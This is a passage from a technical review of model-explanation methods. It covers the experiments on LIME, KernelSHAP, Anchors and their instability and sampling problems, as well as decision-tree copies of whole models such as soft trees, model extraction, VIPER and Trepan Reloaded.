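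In the next experiment, people tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten explanations that listed ten words apiece, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, leaving out the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages, which the participants never saw, rose as they removed words.

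Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so one line of improvements took just under 11 minutes. People removed about 200 words along each line when the messages were selected with SP-LIME, and about 157 when they were selected at random. SP-LIME's selection also led to more accurate classifiers. Everyone in this experiment used LIME explanations, so the results don't show whether people would have found the same words another way, such as by reading a list of the classifier's most influential words.

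The last experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

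Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

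LIME could display this flaw because snow fills particular patches of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches on and off could not explain its predictions, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture.

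## How local surrogates were tested and revised

The weights in a LIME explanation are meant to describe the original model, but from 2018 onwards several groups tested how much they also depend on random sampling, LIME's settings and the artificial inputs it creates. KernelSHAP and Anchors, two methods developed after LIME, each changed the procedure in a different way.

### Explanations that change

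Each run of LIME uses different samples, so two runs on the same input give slightly different weights. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design for this reason. The differences can be visible to a user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which LIME highlighted the patches of an image differently from one run to the next.

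More samples reduce this noise. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the original model is linear, LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the number of samples n grows. The error is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many samples halve the noise. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extended the result to any model with bounded scores. Their proof requires an impractical number of samples to guarantee this, more than 10¹⁶ for ten features, but in their experiments with linear models, LIME's default of 5,000 already gave weights close to the predicted ones.

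Extra samples don't help if two almost identical inputs have truly different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this kind of instability with the ratio

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of weights for input x, and x′ can be any input within a distance of 0.1. A ratio of 5 means that for some neighbour, the weights moved five times as far as the input did. No particular ratio is correct, so the two researchers used it only to compare methods.

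Researchers trained random forests on standard tabular data sets. For each of 200 test cases (100 according to a figure caption), they searched for the nearby input for which the explanation was least stable. In data on Boston house prices, one pair of extremely close inputs had considerably different explanations. They also compared seven explanation methods on a network for handwritten digits. Adding a little random noise to a digit barely changed the network's probabilities but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. Small changes affected all seven methods, and LIME was affected most. LIME's explanations were stable for a simple linear classifier.

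However, the ratio reflects sampling noise as well as the change in input. If two runs on the same patient give explanations that differ by 0.02, and the neighbour is 0.01 away, noise alone can produce a ratio of 2. A search for the worst neighbour will also tend to pick cases where the noise happened to be large.

Garreau and von Luxburg found another likely cause in the way the lime package handles numbers. By default, it divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of training cases, and the explanation refers to the range, such as "cholesterol between 240 and 275". Patients whose values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from noise, but a patient whose cholesterol rises from 274 to 276 may get quite a different one. The package draws values from one normal distribution per feature only if the user turns this step off.

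An explanation may not always need to be stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered a model that reacts to background noise in an image. A developer debugging this model needs an explanation that includes the noise, even if it changes from image to image. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the images would prefer only the stable part of the explanation.

Some of the instability also comes from the models being explained. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022), Khan, Hill and colleagues proved for several explanation methods that smoother models lead to more stable explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a similar guarantee for C-LIME, a continuous variant of LIME. If G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the random changes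 made to the input, C-LIME's weights can move at most G/(2σ) times as far as the input does, so halving the spread doubles this limit.

A stable explanation can also be wrong. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reports a test of three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to supply correct explanations for comparison. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, but its explanations were the most accurate.

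### How wide the neighbourhood should be

LIME's kernel width σ sets how quickly a sample's weight falls with its distance from the input. Suppose a model's risk score depends on one blood measurement, and LIME samples five values of it, counted from the patient's own:

| Difference from the patient's value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Near the patient's measurement, the score rises by 1 per unit, but over the whole range it falls. With weights of exp(−x²/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.58 when σ is 1, about zero when σ is 1.29, and −0.63 when σ is 2. Depending on the kernel width, which few users change, a doctor could conclude that a higher measurement raises the risk, lowers it or makes no difference. *OptiLIME* (2020) shows the same problem on a wavy curve, where a wide kernel produces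 a line that doesn't follow the curve near the chosen point.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018), Laugel, Renard and colleagues tested how well LIME copies a model close to the input. They first trained a random forest on 1,000 artificial points forming two interlocking half-moons. The lines LIME fitted for three different points had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

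To measure this, they drew points evenly from a ball around each case and checked how well LIME's linear model separated the forest's two classes there. They scored the separation by AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For the three cases, LIME scored lower in small balls than in large ones. The "local" surrogate therefore copied the forest's overall boundary better than the part near each case.

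One possible remedy was a narrower kernel, and the group chose the best width for each data set. Their other remedy, called Local Surrogate, finds the nearest point at which the model's answer changes and draws all its samples around that point. The table shows the average score in balls with a radius of 5% of the distance from the case to the farthest point in the data:

| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
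|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel helped little on datasets other than the half-moons, and it did slightly worse on the tennis data. LIME draws its samples from the whole data range, so reducing the weight of distant samples doesn't add nearby ones. TREPAN avoided this problem by generating extra cases inside the region it was describing.

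The comparison is limited because the test points were artificial and an AUC can't be calculated for a ball in which the model gives only one answer. Laugel and colleagues acknowledged that a small ball may miss the boundary. The two methods also have slightly different aims, since sampling around the boundary shows what separates the two classes near the patient, while LIME is meant to describe how the score changes around the patient.

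### What the weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the exact values that LIME's weights converge to. In the simplified version of LIME that they analysed first, when the model being explained is linear, each LIME weight equals the model's own weight multiplied by a factor that depends on LIME's settings. Features that the model ignores correctly get a weight of zero.

However, the factor can be misleading. One of their models had ten features and calculated its score as 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's weights for the first two features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model uses both equally strongly. With a width of 0.53, only the second weight fell to zero. The surrogate's score for the explained case also generally differed from the model's, even though both were linear.

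Their later analysis covered the lime package's default version, which behaves differently. For a linear model, it gives

LIME's weight = λ (m* − m̄)

where λ is the model's weight for the feature, m* is the average sampled value in the patient's range, and m̄ is the mean of the averages in the other ranges. The kernel width doesn't appear in this formula, so changing it can't hide a feature of a linear model. But the number of ranges can.

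Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, the patient's value is 1, and λ is 2. With four ranges, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The patient is in the third range, whose average is 2.5, and the other three averages have a mean of −0.83, so LIME's weight is 2 × (2.5 + 0.83) = 6.67. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The patient is in the middle range, whose average is 0, and the other four averages also have a mean of 0, so LIME's weight is 0. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of ranges from four to five in a similar experiment with ten features, all ten weights fell to nearly zero.

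The kernel width matters for models that aren't linear. In a test with a model trained on wine data, one feature's weight changed sign as the width varied. The researchers recommended a large width to avoid the range where weights change erratically, and they considered the default satisfactory.

With a very large width, each weight becomes proportional to a simple difference:

average score of samples that share the patient's range for that feature − average score of all samples

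This is easy to understand and fairly stable, but a sample counts equally however much it differs from the patient in other ways, which is close to what Laugel and colleagues had criticised. Making the kernel extremely narrow doesn't work either, because then only samples in exactly the same ranges as the patient count, and a linear model can't learn anything from samples with identical inputs. *s-LIME* (2022) extends LIME to try to resolve this conflict between locality and fidelity.

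### Samples unlike any real case

LIME draws the features of tabular data independently, so it creates combinations that rarely or never occur. Suppose two medical tests detect the same defect. Each is positive for half of all patients, and the two agree for 98% of them. Two models calculate a risk score from the results:

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Share of patients | Share of LIME's samples | Model A | Model B |
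|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 49% | 25% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Negative | Negative | 49% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Positive | Negative | 1% | 25% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Negative | Positive | 1% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For a patient with two positive results, LIME gives tests 1 and 2 weights of −0.1 and 0.9 for model A, and 0.9 and −0.1 for model B. Both of LIME's linear models fit perfectly, so R², its measure of fit, is 1 at any kernel width. But models A and B give identical scores to 98% of patients. The explanations differ only because of cases where one test is positive and the other negative, which make up half of LIME's samples.

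These explanations correctly describe the two formulas. An engineer worried about faulty test equipment might want to know the difference, but it is mostly irrelevant to a doctor who wants to know how the models treat ordinary patients.

By scoring TREPAN's trees on real cases, Craven found that a similar generator had lowered their fidelity on the telephone-fault task. LIME's R² is calculated on artificial samples, so it does not reveal the problem in the medical example.

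When they analysed the simplified version, Garreau and von Luxburg thought sampling from the true distribution was not so important, since the samples serve to explore the model around the case. This is reasonable for the linear models they studied, which follow the same formula everywhere, but a more flexible model may behave differently outside its training data. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, warn that altering dependent features separately forces a model to extrapolate to combinations it never trained on, which can make the explanation misleading. Explainers that query unrealistic inputs can also be deliberately misled. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list unrealistic samples and manipulation among the common failures of such methods.

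### KernelSHAP: the same regression with different weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's weighted regression but replaced its kernel. Their method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a payout fairly among the players in a game. Here the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's score for this input and its average score. If v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

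φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets that don't contain i. This is the feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could become known.

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that add up one number per feature, as LIME's do, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers and a baseline add up exactly to the model's score. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's weights can violate local accuracy and consistency because its kernel was chosen informally.

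To obtain Shapley values from the regression, KernelSHAP gives each set S the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three features has a weight of 0.25, and a set of two has 0.125. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the original exactly on both. In practice a program can treat these two matches as constraints on an ordinary regression, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes.

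KernelSHAP gives an input with only one feature left the same weight as an input with only one feature missing, whereas LIME would give the first much less weight because it is further from the original. KernelSHAP is still local in that it explains one prediction, but it no longer weights samples by how close they are to the original.

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either fever or a cough, and 2 with both. Consider a patient who has both. The baseline is 0, so local accuracy requires

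φ_fever + φ_cough = 2

With two features, each single-symptom set has a weight of 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = ½. The regression therefore minimises

½(5 − φ_fever)² + ½(5 − φ_cough)²

subject to that constraint, and both values come out as 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives the same answer. Fever adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, and the average is 1.

LIME's answer would depend on the kernel. If each missing symptom multiplies a sample's weight by k, LIME's weight for fever is (5k − 3)/(1 + k). This is 1 when k is 1, 0 when k is 0.6, and −1.67 when k is 0.2. The weight for fever can be negative because taking away this patient's fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley value instead describes fever's share of the difference between this patient and someone with no symptoms. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are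 dependent*, make the same point more generally, that Shapley values explain the difference from the overall average, while LIME explains the difference from a local average.

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the sickness score between the two symptoms. Another 52 people divided a profit of 5 dollars among three men whose scores on a set of questions were 5, 4 and 0, with the profit equal to the highest score. The Shapley values for this problem are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. People's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods tested. But both tasks involved dividing credit, which is what Shapley values are designed to do. Lundberg and Lee didn't test whether people could use the values to predict what a model would do.

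Despite its name, local accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate matches the original model on similar inputs. In the sickness example, the linear model is exact for the patient with both symptoms and for someone with none, but for someone with only a fever it gives 1, while the original model gives 5.

An exact calculation with M features needs 2^M sets of features, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for 30, so KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than an earlier sampling method to reach similar accuracy. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) cites a proof that the estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows.

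### Shapley values for dependent features

The expected score v(S) should be an average over cases that share the patient's values for the features in S. KernelSHAP simplifies this by filling in the other features from randomly chosen training cases, whether or not they resemble the patient. Each set of filled-in values comes from a single real case, so those values fit one another, but they may conflict with the values kept from the patient. With the two medical tests, KernelSHAP will combine a positive result on test 1 with a negative result on test 2 half the time.

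Aas and colleagues warned that the resulting explanations may be very wrong, even for a linear model. They proposed estimating how the missing features are distributed among cases that share the known values. For model A, if test 1 is known to be positive, test 2 is positive with probability 0.98, so the expected score is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.882. These are the Shapley values for the patient with two positive results:

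| Model and method | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, independent features | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Model B, independent features | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Model A, dependent features | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Model B, dependent features | 0.21 | 0.19 |

When the calculation accounts for dependence between features, two models that agree on almost all patients get almost the same explanation. In experiments with linear and non-linear models, Aas and colleagues' method approximated the true Shapley values more accurately than KernelSHAP did. The *shapr* package (2025) does this kind of calculation in R and Python.

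However, "true" here refers to the definition that takes dependence into account, which not everyone wants. Suppose a third model ignores test 1 and calculates 0.1 + 0.8 × test 2. Under that definition, test 1 still gets a value of 0.19, because a positive test 1 makes a positive test 2 more likely. A regulator checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does. Molnar and colleagues note that such repairs change what an explanation means and can break the method.

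Aas and colleagues also suggested grouping dependent features and adding up their values, which avoids some of the disagreement. The two tests' combined value is 0.40 in every row of the table.

### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

A LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to, so a reader who sees a positive weight for "not" in one review may wrongly expect the same in the next. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who also designed LIME, replaced the linear model with an if-then rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule might be that the model predicts "positive" whenever both "not" and "bad" are present.

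Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x:

precision(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ], for altered inputs z that satisfy A

coverage(A) = Pr[ z satisfies A ], for altered inputs z in general

A rule's precision is its fidelity within the region it describes, and its coverage is the size of that region. Ribeiro and colleagues called a rule an anchor if its precision was at least 95%. Their program returns the anchor with the highest coverage among those it finds.

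The program starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. To compare candidates, it draws altered inputs that satisfy each rule, runs the model on them, and calculates upper and lower limits for the rule's precision. It draws more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It accepts a rule as an anchor once the lower limit exceeds 95%, with the risk of error set at 5%.

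For one rule chosen in advance, 59 matching answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that its precision is above 95%. If its true precision were only 95%, the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With one mismatch, 93 answers are needed. TREPAN used almost the same test to decide when to stop splitting a leaf, and required 52. The Anchors program needs more samples because it tests many rules and checks the results repeatedly.

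The subset queries in TREPAN's 1994 forerunner also tested rules about whole regions, but a single exception was enough to reject a rule. In the toy network, the short rule "inputs 1 and 2 are on" fails this test because the network outputs no when input 5 is also on and input 3 is off.

Whether Anchors accepts the rule depends on how often the exceptions occur. If inputs 3 and 5 are each on half the time, the rule has a precision of 75% and fails. If input 5 is on only 5% of the time, the precision is 97.5% and the rule passes. Anchors can therefore find short rules even when every short rule has exceptions.

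The guarantee applies only to the altered inputs. For tabular data, the program keeps the features named in the rule and takes the others from a single real row, which preserves more dependencies between features than LIME's sampling. For text, it replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it pastes other pictures over the parts that the rule doesn't mention, producing results that Ribeiro and colleagues called bizarre.

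A prediction close to the model's decision boundary may have no short anchor. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor listed nine of his 12 features, so the rule applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues thought a LIME explanation might be more useful in such cases.

### Anchors on real cases and with people

Unlike the original LIME experiments, the main test of Anchors measured agreement with the model on real held-out cases, as Craven had done. Ribeiro and colleagues took explanations from one part of the data and applied them to another. A simulated user either applied LIME's linear model to every new case, or applied it only where its score was above a threshold. They chose the threshold using the test answers, so that LIME matched the anchors' precision. These are the averages per explanation for models made of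 400 boosted trees:

| Task | Anchors, precision | LIME applied everywhere, precision | Anchors, coverage | LIME with threshold, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Re-arrest after prison | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Loan repayment | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |

The anchors roughly met their target precision, but each one covered only a small part of the data. For a neural network that predicted re-arrest, an anchor covered 1.1% of cases on average. Ten anchors chosen to complement one another together covered about half of the re-arrest cases.

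The same three researchers had found in an earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), that two anchors covered 65% of cases in the income data and 81% in hospital readmission data. So a few rules can describe most of what some complex models do, which weakens the argument that global copies of such models must be unreadable.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine learning course. The students saw one or two explanations, then predicted the model's answers to new cases, and could choose "I don't know". Two of the tasks used the income and re-arrest data, and the other two used a system that answers questions about pictures. The table shows the results after one explanation:

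| Task | LIME, correct when answering | LIME, cases answered | Anchors, correct when answering | Anchors, cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 98.1% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| First picture | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

Students who saw an anchor also answered faster, taking 13.0 seconds per prediction on the income task, compared with 28.5 seconds for students who saw a LIME explanation. On the first picture, students with no explanation were right 61.5% of the time, and LIME users did worse. But after a second explanation, LIME users were slightly more precise than anchor users on the income task, at 89.9% against 87.4%.

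Multiplying the columns suggests that on the income task, LIME users predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while Anchors users predicted about 43% correctly and none wrongly. Anchors is clearly better for someone who must avoid false confidence, but someone who has to guess in every case may learn more from LIME.

### Evaluations up to 2026

No method has emerged as the most faithful. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

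Part of this disagreement is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method of this kind can meet every one of a small set of reasonable requirements. They argue that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep, so it often makes little sense to ask which of two explanations is correct. In the medical tests, for example, the two kinds of Shapley value are used to answer different questions about the same model. But this doesn't explain every difference, since LIME's weight of 6.67 fell to zero for the same question when only the number of ranges changed.

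Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use such explanations, so that readers can see the assumptions behind them. For a local surrogate, those assumptions include how the method generates its samples and what it compares the input with. Their survey appeared in July 2026 but covers research published up to the end of 2024, with one addition from 2025, so it can't show whether the newest methods do better.

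Local surrogates are harder to apply to language models than to tabular data because a chatbot's reply may be hundreds of words long. LIME and KernelSHAP explain a number, and Anchors checks whether two answers are the same. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues explained only one feature of an output at a time, such as why a translation contained the Portuguese word "Esta", and left explaining whole outputs for later work. Someone could remove words from a prompt and measure how likely a language model is to give a fixed reply, but those prompts would be as artificial as LIME's shortened reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues also listed realistic ways to alter inputs as an open problem, and it affects every method that queries a model with altered inputs.

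## Readable copies of whole models after 2015

LIME and its successors explained one prediction at a time, but from 2017 onwards several groups again fitted decision trees as readable copies of whole models. Some wanted to inspect the original model, as Craven had, and others planned to use the tree in its place.

### Trees with soft branches

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained trees on a network's soft targets. Each test in such a tree is a small classifier. It multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds a bias, and turns the sum into the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

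p(x) = σ( β (w · x + b) )

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If the sum in brackets is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 10. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, which the tree also learns in training.

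Ordinary tree learners choose one test at a time and never revise it. Soft branches change gradually as the weights change, so Frosst and Hinton could fix the tree's size in advance and train all its tests together, as in a neural network. They minimised

loss = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_ℓ(k)

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Q_ℓ(k) is that leaf's probability for class k, and T_k is the target probability. (This follows their description in words. Their printed formula also takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined.) They added a penalty for tests that sent nearly every case the same way, because such tests tended to stop learning.

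The targets combined the correct labels with the teacher's probabilities. These are the accuracies on handwritten digits (MNIST), final results of the board game Connect 4, and capital letters described by simple measurements:

| Data | Tree trained on labels | Tree trained with soft targets | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
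| Letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The tree kept about half of the teacher's advantage on MNIST but only 17% on the letters. Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that the tree agreed with its teacher on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the digits and between 76.9% and 85.1% of the letters.

The tree uses only the most probable leaf to make a prediction, so the explanation is the list of tests on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every test in the tree. Even one path is long by Craven's standards, because in a tree eight levels deep it has eight tests, each with a weight for each of the 784 pixels in a digit's image.

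These weights are easier to read as pictures than as lists of 784 numbers. One test near the bottom of a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s by checking for ink in the two places where an 8 closes its loops. In the Connect 4 tree, the first test separates games played at the edges of the board from those played in the centre. The method therefore avoids part of the problem with testing single pixels, but a weighted sum of 20 blood measurements could not be viewed as a picture.

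### Sampling from clusters

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept ordinary tests of one feature at a time and improved the queries. They first fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the training data:

p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ)

Here φⱼ is the share of cases in cluster j, and μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the mean and spread of feature i in that cluster. This has the same form as the naive Bayes model that Bucila and colleagues tested in 2006.

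To work on a leaf, the program needs inputs that satisfy every test on the path to it. It calculates how likely each cluster is to produce such an input, picks a cluster at random according to those probabilities, and draws a value for each feature from the part of its range that the tests allow.

For example, suppose half the patients belong to a younger cluster with an average cholesterol of 180, and half to an older cluster with an average of 260, both with a standard deviation of 20. If the path requires cholesterol above 220, 2.3% of the younger cluster and 97.7% of the older one qualify. The program therefore draws 97.7% of its artificial patients from the older cluster and gives them ages typical of that cluster. If it drew age and cholesterol separately, half of these patients would be young.

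A mixture is a very simple case of the Bayesian network that Craven had proposed for TREPAN. Bastani and colleagues also dropped m-of-n tests, so each path only sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, which makes it easy to draw inputs that satisfy those limits.

They compared their trees with trees that CART, a standard tree learner, built from the original model's answers on the training cases alone. This baseline resembles the version of TREPAN without generated inputs. The scores below are F1 scores for agreement with the original model. F1 combines the share of the tree's positive answers that the original also gives with the share of the original's positive answers that the tree also gives.

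| Data | Original model | Training cases | With generated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 569 cases | Random forest | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Breast cancer, 569 cases | Neural network | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology, 366 cases | Random forest | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Dermatology, 366 cases | Neural network | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer, 97 cases | Random forest | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Prostate cancer, 97 cases | Neural network | 0.820 | 0.842 |

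Generated queries helped every time, though often only a little. They helped most on the smallest data set, which fits Craven's finding that they matter most when real cases are scarce.

The queries also made the trees more stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a forest that predicted diabetes risk and measured how often two trees had the same test in the same position. With 20,000 samples, the average was 67%. It was 25% for the born again trees method, which drew inputs from the same mixture but discarded those that did not reach the leaf, so it ran short of data lower in the tree.

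They proved that as the number of samples grows, their trees converge to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. This guarantees stability but not fidelity, because even that tree may be a poor copy of the original model.

### What readers learned from the trees

In the same study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about the diabetes forest using either a tree with 31 nodes or a shorter list of if-then rules. They did at least as well with the tree, and significantly better overall. When asked which part of the explanation applied to a certain group of patients, 91% answered correctly with the tree, against 65% with the rules.

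Someone can read a copy correctly and still be wrong about the original model. The researchers therefore worked out the forest's answers to four of the five diabetes questions by averaging its predictions over suitable artificial patients. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions, and the rule list's matched on three.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree also predicted a low risk of diabetes for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data supported this, since patients in the group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with an earlier visit. The researchers confirmed that the forest behaved the same way. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who needed preventive care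 might have withdrawn that care from people who were benefiting from it.

The forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true diagnoses. The tree copied from it was useful for finding the forest's faults, but would have been a bad guide to diabetes.

### Copying a player

A workshop version of the study, Bastani, Kim and Bastani's *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), reports results for trees that copy a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The original controller earned the maximum reward of 200. A tree built with generated queries agreed with it on 86.8% of test states and earned 190. A tree fitted only to recorded states agreed almost as often, on 83.8% of test states, but earned only 35.6.

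Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed a method for such cases, called VIPER. It copies a policy, which is a model that chooses an action in each situation, or state. VIPER uses the original's estimate of the long-term value of every action, written Q(s, a), to give each state s a weight:

weight(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

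VIPER weights each state by the most value that a wrong choice there could lose. In Craven's elevator case, the tree and the network disagreed mainly where stopping and continuing had almost equal values, and VIPER would largely ignore such states. If the two values were 10 and 9.9, the state's weight would be 0.1. If they were 10 and 2, the weight would be 8, which is 80 times as much.

The procedure builds on DAgger, the method in which an expert labels situations that the learner has reached:

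1. Run the original policy and record the states it meets.
2. Label each state with the original's chosen action.
3. Draw a new sample of these states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree, add the states it meets to the collection, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Unlike Craven's elevator experiment, VIPER puts each new tree in control, so later trees also learn from the situations that earlier trees' mistakes create.

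Bastani and colleagues proved that the value a copy loses at each step, added up over a whole run, equals the difference in total reward between it and the original. How often the copy agrees with the original has no such connection to reward. Their example is a corridor in which the expert walks left and takes a turning just before the end to collect a prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. In a version with ten decisions, a policy that always goes left agrees with the expert on nine but misses the turning and gets nothing, while a policy that always goes right agrees on only one and collects nearly as much as the expert.

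On the video game Pong, the original network won every point, for a score of 21. VIPER matched this score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger with plain agreement needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the two needed 127 and 3,459 nodes. (Both methods used seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, where the network saw the screen.)

The weights have a weakness when there are more than two actions. If two actions are equally good and a third is disastrous, the state gets a high weight, and training then puts heavy emphasis on copying an arbitrary choice between the two good ones.

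### Proving things about the copy

VIPER's purpose was to produce trees that a program could check mathematically, which is much harder to do with a network. In a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall, both the network and a 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 trial games. A checking program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, so copying had introduced the fault.

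Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. They had no comparable proof for the network, which might have its own faults. The tree's fault had not shown up in fifty perfect games, and a fidelity score computed from the same games could easily have missed it too.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through a deep VIPER tree by hand, even though each action follows from explicit rules. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the copy will perform badly if no tree of reasonable size approximates the original model well.

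### TREPAN with familiar concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, revised TREPAN itself and tested the result on readers, which Craven had not done. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, favours features that stand for general concepts, on the theory that people understand these more easily. It takes the concepts from an ontology, a formal description of a subject that records, for instance, that a loan applicant is a kind of person. The information content of a feature is

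IC = 1 − log(number of concepts it covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

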